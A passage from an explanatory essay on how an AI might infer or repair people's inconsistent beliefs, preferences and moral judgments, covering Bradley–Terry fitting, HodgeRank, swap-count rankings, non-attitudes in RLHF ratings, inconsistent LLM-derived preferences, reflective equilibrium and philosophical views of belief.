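Part of the problem was unclear instructions. Another test used pairs of similar tasks, where only one task in each pair required the model to ask a question or propose a change. GPT-6-Astra got both tasks right in 77% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98% when the instructions stated what a complete response should contain.

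Instead of asking, an AI could try to infer from the conversation what the person would give up. Kurmaz (2026) tested this in *AWARE-US* with fictional car buyers. Each buyer had some basic requirements, plus two or four others that no car in the catalogue could meet together, and the AI had to drop whichever of these others mattered least to the buyer. The best method chose correctly 56% of the time. Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time with four to choose from and 50% with two.

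GPT-5 wrote these buyers' descriptions to include clues to their priorities. Real people may give fewer clues about which of their probability judgments they would abandon, and an AI that guesses should at least tell them which judgment it has changed.

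## Can inconsistent preferences and moral judgments be repaired in the same way?

Preferences can contradict one another much as probabilities do, and part of the method for repairing probabilities works for preferences too. Andrews pairs de Finetti's theorem with Afriat's theorem from economics, about how people spend a budget as prices change. By Afriat's theorem, a single utility function (a score for how much a person wants each basket of goods) can explain all of that person's choices if and only if the choices pass a consistency test. The test is that if a chain of choices shows that the person prefers one basket to another, they never buy the second when the first would have cost less.

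Suppose a shopper spends £10 on four melons at £2 each and two loaves at £1 each. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends £10 on two melons and four loaves. Each week the other basket would have cost only £8, so the two choices imply opposite preferences. Afriat also proposed an index of how serious such a conflict is. This conflict disappears if we count only alternatives that cost less than 80% of the budget, so the shopper scores 0.8, where 1 is perfectly consistent.

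So an AI can also measure how far preferences are from being consistent and look for the nearest consistent ones. But there is no outcome to check those preferences against. When a race ends, everyone can see whether A won, and the dominance theorem is about how close credences are to that result. No later event shows whether the shopper was right to prefer melons. The shopper may report enjoying one basket more, but that is another judgment from the same person. The guarantee that repair improves accuracy therefore has no counterpart for preferences.

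### A cycle that standard training erases

Suppose someone repeatedly compares three flats in pairs. They choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. This is a preference cycle. If they held these preferences firmly and would pay £1 to swap any flat for one they preferred, an opponent could move them from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. They would have lost £3 for nothing, which is the equivalent of a Dutch book.

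Developers who train language models on people's choices usually give each option a score s and assume that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training fits the scores that make the observed choices most likely. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each flat wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so all three have the same total. The best fit therefore gives them equal scores and predicts that each flat has a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

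This fit projects the person's choice frequencies onto the frequencies that some set of scores could produce. Making the observed choices as likely as possible is the same as minimising reversed binary KL between the two. In the model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A, which always add up to zero. The person's log-odds are 0.847 for each pair and add up to 2.54, so no set of scores can reproduce them exactly.

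The projection erases the difference between this person and someone who doesn't care which flat they get. Both end up with three equal scores, although this person has a clear tendency in every comparison. The projection also makes the AI worse at predicting what the person will choose. Predicting 50% for each pair instead of 70% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25. The dominance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every possible outcome is in the consistent set. A person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A on the same afternoon, and no set of scores is consistent with all three choices.

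A different definition of consistency gives a very different repair. Suppose the person always has a definite ranking in mind, but it changes with their mood. Any ranking of the three flats agrees with at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so the three percentages can't total more than 200%, but the person's total 210%. Projection by squared distance lowers each figure by 3.3 points to 66.7%, which would fit someone who switched equally often between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. By this standard the person is almost consistent, whereas fitting scores changes every figure by 20 points. The AI's designer has to choose which preferences count as consistent, while the laws of probability settle this for probabilities.

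### Keeping the cycle, counting swaps or declining to rank

An AI could keep a record of what the scores leave out. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for this, usually called HodgeRank. The method turns each comparison into a number, such as its log-odds, and finds the scores whose differences best fit those numbers by least squares. It gives both the scores and the remainder, which consists entirely of cycles.

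In the original example, the scores are equal and the remainder accounts for all of the person's preferences. Suppose instead that the person chooses C over A only 60% of the time.

| Choice | Frequency | Log-odds | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part | Prediction from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 | 54% |
| B over C | 70% | 0.847 | 0.147 | 0.700 | 54% |
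| C over A | 60% | 0.405 | −0.295 | 0.700 | 43% |

The scores now rank the flats A, B, C. But the cyclic part accounts for 92% of the total squared log-odds, so this ranking describes very little of how the person chooses. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. An assistant that saw only the scores would recommend flat A without knowing that the case for it was weak.

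HodgeRank also separates cycles among three options from longer ones, which can appear when people haven't compared every pair. This helps show which parts of a ranking to trust. In one of the paper's examples, gourmets might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still prefer everything in the second group to everything in the first. An AI could then rely on the broad ranking and ignore the order within each group.

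Jiang and colleagues stress that a person who uses several criteria can produce a cycle without making an error. Suppose the flats rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on size and C, A, B on location, and the person picks whichever flat is better on two of the three. A beats B on price and location, B beats C on price and size, and C beats A on size and location. The person has applied the same rule each time and misjudged nothing. To choose among all three flats, they need a further rule, such as how much location matters compared with price, and that rule can't be inferred from the cycle.

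Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, choose the ranking that requires the fewest swaps. For each observed choice, they count how many of the available options a candidate ranking places above the one the person chose, then add up these counts. If the person in the original example compares each pair ten times, the ranking ABC conflicts with three choices between A and B, three between B and C, and seven between C and A. That makes 13 swaps, but BCA and CAB also need 13, so the method can't separate them. If C beats A only six times in ten, ABC needs 12 swaps and every other ranking needs at least 14.

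Counting swaps and fitting scores can disagree about which option is best. Suppose someone chooses A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. In 100 comparisons of each pair, the ranking A, B, C conflicts with 95 choices and B, A, C with 105, so counting swaps puts A first. But B wins 140 of its 200 comparisons, mostly against C, while A wins only 110. Standard training therefore gives B the highest score and predicts that B will beat A 61% of the time, although the person usually chooses A.

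In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) leave such conflicts unresolved. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The table compares the four methods.

| Method | All three choices 70% | C over A only 60% | A over B 55%, A over C 55%, B over C 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Three-way tie | A, B, C | B, A, C |
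| HodgeRank | Three-way tie, 100% cyclic | A, B, C, 92% cyclic | B, A, C, 33% cyclic |
| Fewest swaps | Three rankings tie | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks more pairs when a person always makes the same choice from the same options. Suppose someone always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and picks A when all three are available. The rule ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked because the person chooses C from the pair and A from the three. The fewest-swaps ranking is A, B, C, which overrides only the choice of C over A.

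The right method depends on what the AI has to do. An assistant that must book a flat today can use the swap count, which produces a recommendation and is easy to explain to the user. HodgeRank suits developers with large datasets because it needs only a standard least-squares calculation and avoids a search through every possible ranking, of which there are more than three million for just ten options. An AI that reports what someone wants has more reason to follow Bernheim and Rangel, who allow it to discard a choice only with independent evidence of a mistake, such as a misread label. When choices are noisy, though, their rule will often leave the AI with nothing to report.

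### Telling preferences from mistakes

To discard mistakes, an AI has to know which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't learn this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The AI observes only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the same actions.

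Suppose someone always chooses flat C over flat A. They may want C and choose well, or want A and choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations that would fit any behaviour at all:

- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

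Watching the person longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what they would do in every situation. Error models for probabilities at least require the underlying beliefs to be coherent, but the proof sets no limits on what the person might want.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that the three extreme explanations are among the simplest. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

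They argue for this last step but don't prove it. One objection is that the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The extreme ones are built from that behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer. The paper's reasoning would also suggest that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which few would accept. But the objection doesn't help with another of the paper's results. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

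Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge each other irrational. But an AI can't simply copy these judgments, because they vary between cultures, and even one person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

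Later studies show how much we can learn about people's preferences under different assumptions about how they choose. The usual assumption is that the more someone prefers one option to another, the more often they choose it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines someone who is still working out how to get what they want. It finds that if we assume only that they eventually stop making serious mistakes, we can infer their favourite action in each situation from their behaviour, but not how they rank the rest. Under the usual assumption, we can also infer how strongly they prefer one action to another from how often they choose each. Standard training relies on the same idea when it treats a 95% preference as stronger than a 55% one.

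That assumption is wrong for biases that push choices in one direction. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when people discount the future in this way, an AI can't learn enough about their preferences from their behaviour to work out what would be best for them.

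An AI could instead try to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that this could beat assuming the wrong bias. However, learning the bias required replacing an exact model of planning with an approximate one, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. The paper recommends combining data with what we already know about human biases.

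An AI can also learn more by intervening than by watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. It then seems to succeed 70% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really does succeed that often. If the same kind of misperception affects every option, no test based only on the user's choices can do better than guessing whether they are biased.

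Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If the AI makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident user with confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with enough failures, the AI can distinguish the two users to any desired level of reliability. But the proof depends on their model of how users learn, and an assistant using this method would have to make its user's choices fail on purpose. Asking the person is usually easier to justify, even though their answer may also be biased.

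### Ratings with no preference behind them

All these methods assume that there is a preference to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that there is often no such preference behind the ratings developers use to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They draw on decades of survey research into non-attitudes, the answers people give to questions on which they have no view. In one dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The average is about 53, but it is hard to see what preference that would describe.

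The researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which someone rated the same exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Another 9% looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and only one case looked like a real but unsettled preference. These percentages apply only to the 44 inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges anyone could have a preference about.

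An AI should give non-attitudes little or no weight, whereas a constructed preference contains some information about what the person cares about. Neither scores nor HodgeRank can separate the two. Someone with no view about the three flats would choose each one about half the time and leave no cyclic remainder, and so would someone who has thought about them and finds them equally good.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied a dataset in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the dataset for *PluriHarms* to study disagreement, so most of the requests are borderline. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and an equivalent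 request at 0.

Filtering out inconsistent raters seems to change the majority verdict on about 11% of requests, rather than the 18.6% given in the best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 requests and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The published figure appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

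The more consistent half also rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, about 6.6 points, so a developer who filtered the data this way would train a stricter model.

Whether that model would better reflect people's values depends on how the researchers measured consistency. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of a person's ratings within each theme with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy request about the same counts as consistent. Someone who judges each request by how dangerous it is can look almost random, because each theme includes both mild and severe requests. The filter may therefore remove some raters who have clear views that don't follow the themes.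 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better models. Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test of consistency, and they estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add about 5% to the cost.

### When a language model supplies the preferences

Some assistants give a language model a short description of a user's tastes and ask it to estimate what the user would want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates were consistent with each other. They gave six models descriptions of imaginary users and asked how much each user would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to like it and another offer equally.

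Suppose room A costs $150 and room B costs $200, and a model estimates that the user would pay up to $180 for A and $260 for B. A is then worth $30 more than its price and B $60 more, so B is the better deal by $30. But when the model compares the offers directly, it estimates that B would have to be $10 cheaper for the user to like them equally, which makes A the better deal by $10. The three answers therefore conflict by $40. Projection by squared distance, the same calculation as for the A/B race, divides this conflict equally among them. It raises A's value to $193.33, lowers B's to $246.67, and makes B the better deal by $3.33, so the assistant books B.

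For each imaginary user, Ford and colleagues assigned every item a dollar value, choosing the values that best fit all of a model's answers, and measured the remaining error. They asked each question 15 times to average out random variation. Five of the six models gave answers that no set of values could explain for all nine users. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, gave such answers for four users.

| Type of item | Remaining error, as a share of typical prices |
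|---|---|
| Flights | 2.1% to 5.0% |
| Apartments | 1.6% to 6.1% |
| Hotel rooms | 18.9% to 44.9% |

The hotel figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the questions had a different structure. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers. In those cases, an assistant's recommendation could depend on how its developer worded the question.

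The study had no real users, so it can't show which answers were closer to what anyone wanted, or whether people would do better. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people's preference cycles mostly involve options they like about equally, and that serious cycles are rare once researchers allow for random variation in choices. If so, an assistant that repairs preferences supplied by a language model may be correcting contradictions the user never had. It should check a few important comparisons with the user before treating the fitted values as the user's own.

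### Moral judgments and reflective equilibrium

Moral judgments raise a further problem because people disagree about which rules such judgments should obey. In the harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version with worse abuse. An AI could assume that the graphic version must be at least as harmful. Projection by squared distance would then rate both at 53, which is probably nobody's view. The person may have misread the scale. But other rules are much less certain than this one, and a person who notices that a judgment conflicts with a rule may reasonably give up the rule.

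Philosophers call the process of adjusting judgments and principles to each other reflective equilibrium. The political philosopher John Rawls made the method famous, but Armstrong and Mindermann list it among the proposals for finding people's values that remain "underdefined and disputed". Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, address the first complaint with a formal model. It starts with a person's initial judgments, a list of possible principles, and the logical relations between them. It then scores each combination of principles and revised judgments on three qualities:

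- **Account:** how well the principles fit the revised judgments.
- **Systematicity:** how much follows from how few principles.
- **Faithfulness:** how far the revised judgments preserve the initial ones.

The total is a weighted sum of the three. Faithfulness corresponds to distance in projection, except that adding a judgment on a new question carries no penalty. The process alternates between choosing the best principles for the current judgments and choosing the best judgments for the current principles, and stops when neither changes.

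A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to lie to a customer about a faulty car, wrong to lie to a patient about a diagnosis, and fine to lie to a friend about a surprise party. The single principle "lying is always wrong" overturns the judgment about the party. Two principles, that lying about serious matters is wrong and that lying about trivial ones is fine, preserve all three judgments. If each overturned judgment adds a penalty of 1 point and each principle adds s points, the totals are s + 1 for the single principle and 2s for the pair. The single principle scores better if s is more than 1.

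The person's judgments don't determine s, and no outcome will reveal it. The result also depends on which questions the AI asks, as it does for projection. If the AI also asks about praising a dull meal, and the person thinks that lie is fine too, the single principle overturns two judgments and scores highest only if s is more than 2. The full model can also stop at different results depending on where it starts, and it can miss the combination with the highest total.

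An AI could avoid settling these questions by running the model with many weights and starting points and comparing the results. In the example, lying to the customer and lying to the patient come out wrong for every value of s, and only the verdict on the party changes. The AI could act on the first two verdicts and ask the person about the party.

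## Is the repaired belief still the person's own?

Projection changes the person's 70% for "A or B" to 76.7%. If an assistant then tells a colleague that the person thinks "A or B" has a 76.7% chance, it attributes to the person a figure they never gave and may never have considered. Whether that statement is true depends on what it takes to have a belief. Philosophers disagree about this, and their views would lead an assistant to record the same three answers differently.

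### Belief as the best interpretation

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes two ways of thinking about belief. In the first, whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is a fact about what is going on inside them, like whether they have caught a virus. In the second, the answer depends partly on what the questioner is interested in, as it does when we ask whether someone has style. Dennett's own position, a form of interpretivism, borrows from both. He holds that people really do have beliefs, but that we can discover a person's beliefs only by treating the person as a rational agent and seeing how well this predicts their behaviour.

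We start by assuming that the person believes the truths that matter to them, provided they have had a chance to learn them. We also assume that they accept everything that follows from their beliefs and that no two of their beliefs conflict. We then relax these assumptions where they turn out to be wrong. An AI that followed this procedure would first attribute coherent probabilities to the person, and would attribute incoherent ones only if it had to.

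Donald Davidson and David Lewis came to similar views by asking how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Davidson's interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together. The interpreter relies on a principle of charity, attributing sensible beliefs unless an error would make the speaker's behaviour easier to understand. A charitable interpreter of the A/B answers would suspect a misunderstanding before concluding that the person was incoherent. The answers are coherent if the person allows a 20% chance of a tie, so the interpreter would first ask about ties.

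One of Lewis's six constraints on interpretation is that the beliefs and desires we attribute to someone must give them good reasons for what they do. Suppose the person turns down the £20 contract that pays out if neither candidate wins. The refusal is odd if they give "A or B" a probability of 70%, but it makes sense if they give it 90%. An interpreter could therefore attribute 90% to someone who said 70%, although a dislike of gambling would also explain the refusal.

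The case for interpretivism is that beliefs help explain what people do only because people mostly draw the obvious conclusions from them. Otherwise, we couldn't use someone's belief that it was raining to predict whether they would take an umbrella. But this argument requires only that people be roughly rational. Someone can be predictable in nearly everything they do and still be 20 points out on one race. Dennett says that irrationality raises "particularly knotty problems" for his method, and sets them aside.

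Interpretivism also leaves the AI with many coherent interpretations to choose from. Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to different temperature scales, which describe the same facts in different numbers. The comparison doesn't fit the A/B example well, because converting 20°C into 68°F doesn't change what we expect of the weather, while 70% and 90% for "A or B" lead to opposite advice about the £20 contract. Lewis thought that if two interpretations met all six constraints perfectly and still differed radically, we must have missed a constraint, though he accepted that milder differences could remain. An AI that followed Lewis might report that the person gives "A or B" a probability between 70% and 90%, and wait for more of their behaviour to narrow the range.

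Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people follow many different standards when they attribute beliefs to each other, and that interpretivists should therefore accept that what someone believes can vary between interpreters. A bookmaker and a friend might then attribute different beliefs to the person without either being wrong. An AI that accepted this would have to state its purpose in attributing the belief.

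### Belief as a fact about the mind

Pettigrew assumes instead that people's actual credences can be incoherent, not only their reports. On this realist view, 50%, 40% and 70% may describe the person's beliefs exactly, and repair then replaces those beliefs with others. Pettigrew calls choosing the nearest coherent credences "minimal mutilation", which also suggests that repair changes the beliefs themselves.

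Realism explains well what happens when people notice a contradiction. The person would probably have to think about which answer to change, and might not know, whereas someone who had believed 76.7% all along would only have to correct their wording. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the rule against contradictory beliefs requires a change but may not specify how to make it. Realism also explains why the person is open to a Dutch book, since someone who believed 76.7% wouldn't sell a ticket on "A or B" for 70p.

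The claim that the person's credence was exactly 70% before anyone asked is harder to defend. Dennett tells a joke about a diner who orders baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" He uses it to show that putting desires into words makes people state them more precisely than they hold them, and he thinks the same happens with beliefs. The person may have had only a vague sense that A or B would probably win, and said 70% because the assistant asked for a number. Someone can be a realist about the vague belief without thinking the person already had a credence of exactly 70%.

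Realism gives an AI a reason to store the original answers together with the questions that produced them. The AI could then suggest 76.7% as a correction, without claiming that the person already believed it.

### Different beliefs in different situations

Lewis also helped to develop the view that a person can have contradictory beliefs and still be rational most of the time. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs were divided into fragments, and he relied on different fragments in different situations, so the three beliefs never guided his actions all at once.

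Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022) turns it into a decision theory that describes one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to the conditions under which the person makes a choice. Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation can stop an unreliable source of beliefs from contaminating all the person's other beliefs, so it isn't always a result of limited brainpower.

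The A/B answers could come from two fragments. When asked about a named candidate, the person might think of recent polls, give A 50% and B 40%, and so treat "A or B" as 90% likely. When asked about the whole field, they might remember how often outsiders win and give "A or B" 70%. Each fragment is coherent. Projection gives "A or B" 76.7%, which matches neither fragment and might never guide anything the person does.

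If this is right, an AI that wants to predict the person should keep both fragments and learn what activates each. The person might pay up to £10 for the contract on "neither" after reading about A's and B's polls, and up to £30 after reading about past upsets. An AI that has to make one decision for them can't act on both, but it could show them the polls and the history together, since each fragment contains information the other lacks.

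We could explain any contradiction by supposing that the person has one more fragment, so this kind of explanation is informative only if the person keeps giving the same answers under the same conditions.

### What a person is committed to believing

Isaac Levi, in books such as *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), distinguished what people believe from what they are committed to believing. A commitment is like a promise in that people are still bound by it even if they haven't worked out its details or fail to live up to it.

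Suppose the person had given A 50% and B 40%, accepted that A and B can't both win, and never thought about "A or B". Levi's distinction lets an AI say that they are committed to 90% without claiming that they already believe it. This is a natural way to describe much of what an AI would want to infer from someone's answers.

Once the person has also said 70%, no figure for "A or B" fits all their commitments, so they have to give something up. Levi's account is about what they should now conclude, so it gives an AI no reason to look for a figure they secretly had in mind. He also allowed people to suspend judgment between several probability distributions, so the person could treat anything from 70% to 90% as open until they had looked into it.

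An assistant could follow this view by telling the user that their figures for A and B commit them to 90%, although they said 70%. But it shouldn't record commitments as beliefs, because anyone who accepts the basic rules of arithmetic is committed to every theorem that follows from them, including ones nobody has proved.

### Is there a rational self to find?

Economists have had a similar argument about preferences. When someone's choices are inconsistent, many economists try to work out what that person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and they treat those "purified" preferences as the person's own. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach models each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have found many mechanisms that make choices depend on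 context, but they have not found such an agent.

In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. It seems irrational for the value to depend on whether they owned the mug, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. An AI that averaged them would get $5.12, but there is no more reason to think anyone really values the mug at that amount.

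Infante and colleagues develop the point with an imaginary man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. But logic doesn't determine how to weigh pleasure against health, so he may find that neither option is better overall. He could then take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. If so, removing every error from Joe's thinking wouldn't reveal a fixed preference.

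Infante and colleagues discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage responded to the Allais paradox. He at first made choices that broke the independence rule, which he had himself defended. He then redescribed the options as numbered lottery tickets, imagined a third choice that left out the tickets that didn't matter, and used his preference there to change one of his original choices. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what he did, but they see no reason to think that this series of reflections was the only correct one. Another might have led him to change the other choice instead.

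Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that we can sometimes identify a purified preference without supposing an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, it seems clear that he would rather have the fruit. *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), an answer to Hausman with the same title, describes Joe standing before a mirror and regretting the cake. In the cafeteria, though, the same Joe might regret having brought too little money to buy it. He could say which mood shows his true self, but that answer might also depend on where he was when asked.

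By 2022, Hausman had accepted much of the criticism. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022), he writes that economists who purify context-dependent preferences are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists". He now defends policies such as displaying healthy food prominently by appealing to general rules about what is good for people, and no longer relies on what each person secretly prefers.

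Defenders of repair can also define the repaired belief without assuming a hidden self, as the belief that the nearest coherent version of the person would have. This definition makes no claim about anyone's psychology, but they then have to explain why an imaginary person's view should count as this person's view. Several coherent versions may also be equally near. If Joe wants to be healthy, believes that this requires fruit and still intends to have cake, he could remove the conflict with a single change, either by giving up the cake or by giving up on health.

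The objection applies to the A/B example too. Someone with perfect arithmetic would see that 50%, 40% and 70% don't fit together. But they couldn't use arithmetic to decide how much weight to give the polls and the history of upsets, and they might weigh these differently depending on which they had just read about.

This argument has less force, though, if Costello and Watts are right that incoherent answers come from misread memories. The true proportions in a single collection of memories always obey the laws of probability, so there would be coherent figures behind the incoherent answers even without an inner reasoner to produce them. Whether projection uncovers coherent figures or invents them is therefore partly a question for psychologists.

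Infante and colleagues would accept repair that makes a more modest claim. They compare it to an economic model in which every worker lives in exactly one place. An economist using the model has to assign people with two homes to one of them, but doesn't claim to have discovered where they truly live. Similarly, an AI can use 76.7% as a working figure that its calculations need, without claiming to have discovered what the person truly believes.

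### Contradictions, false beliefs and better selves

Removing a contradiction changes much less than correcting a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes someone who values smoking only because they wrongly think it hardly affects their health. Suppose this smoker gives a 5% chance that smoking will kill them and a 90% chance that it won't. Projection changes these figures to 7.5% and 92.5%, which are coherent, but 7.5% is still far below the roughly 50% risk for people who never quit.

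An AI could replace the 7.5% with 50%, which would be a much better forecast. But if it told a doctor that the smoker believes smoking has a 50% chance of killing them, it would be wrong about the smoker, and the doctor might not warn them. The contradiction was in what the smoker said, so an AI could find it without knowing anything about tobacco. To correct the risk estimate, it has to use evidence that the smoker doesn't have or doesn't accept.

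Correcting a person's beliefs can also change what the AI thinks they want. De Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things as means to something else, and that an AI could use these links to infer values it has never seen them act on. Someone who gets a flu vaccine, for example, probably does so to avoid flu. Similarly, if a smoker doesn't know the risk, an AI that knew why they smoked could predict that they would stop wanting to smoke if they learned it. Another smoker might know the risk and want to smoke anyway. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help the first smoker get cigarettes or act on what they would want if they knew better.

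Hausman thinks errors of fact are the easy cases. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want to die, so drinking it was a mistake by her own preferences. Hausman contrasts her with a prediabetic woman who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her, so correcting her facts can't settle whether she truly preferred to eat it. Anyone who calls eating it a mistake has to decide whether her choice or her regret reflects her true preference.

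The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed with one another.

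This proposal includes coherence, but most of the change in a person's views would come from the added knowledge and growth. If the person in the A/B example knew everything relevant to the race, they might know who would win and give "A or B" a probability close to 0% or 100%. We could learn almost nothing about their present belief from that figure. Infante and colleagues' point about Savage also applies here, since people who thought for longer might end up with different wishes depending on what they thought about first.

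An AI should keep separate records of the contradictions it removed, the factual errors it corrected, and its guesses about what the user would think after more reflection. If it gives only the final figure, the user can't tell how much of it came from them.

### What evidence could decide

An improvement in accuracy can't show that a repair has found what someone believes. If the person has a coherent belief and misreported it, projection brings the answers closer to that belief. But if 50%, 40% and 70% are the person's real credences, projection moves the answers away from what they believe, by a distance of 0.115. The summed Brier score improves by 0.0133 in both cases, so we can't use the improvement to distinguish them. Projection even reduced the error of random numbers, which don't express anyone's belief, by about the same proportion as it reduced the intelligence analysts' error.

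Lewis's beliefs about Princeton show that a repair can be accurate without being faithful to the original beliefs. Nassau Street and the railway both run roughly north-east to south-west, but a repair that reached this answer would have misrepresented what Lewis had believed.

A better test is whether the repaired figures predict what the person says next. After the first three answers, an AI could ask how likely it is that neither candidate will win. The figures for A and B imply 10%, the figure for "A or B" implies 30%, and projection gives 23.3%. One reply would prove little, because the person might just subtract 70 from 100. But the AI could ask many sets of questions on different days and see which figures come closest on average. Even figures that predict the person's answers perfectly may not match their beliefs. If someone believes 70% but a faulty memory always pulls their reports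 towards 66%, then 66% predicts their answers better than the 70% they actually believe.

Repeating the questions helps the AI separate beliefs from answers people make up on the spot, because a person with a non-attitude will tend to give scattered figures. If the person keeps giving 50%, 40% and 70%, random error is a poor explanation for the conflict. Stable figures would fit either fragmented beliefs or genuinely incoherent ones. The AI could try to tell these apart by varying the situation, for example by mentioning past upsets before asking about A. If the person's beliefs are fragmented, their figures for A and B should fall towards ones that fit 70%.

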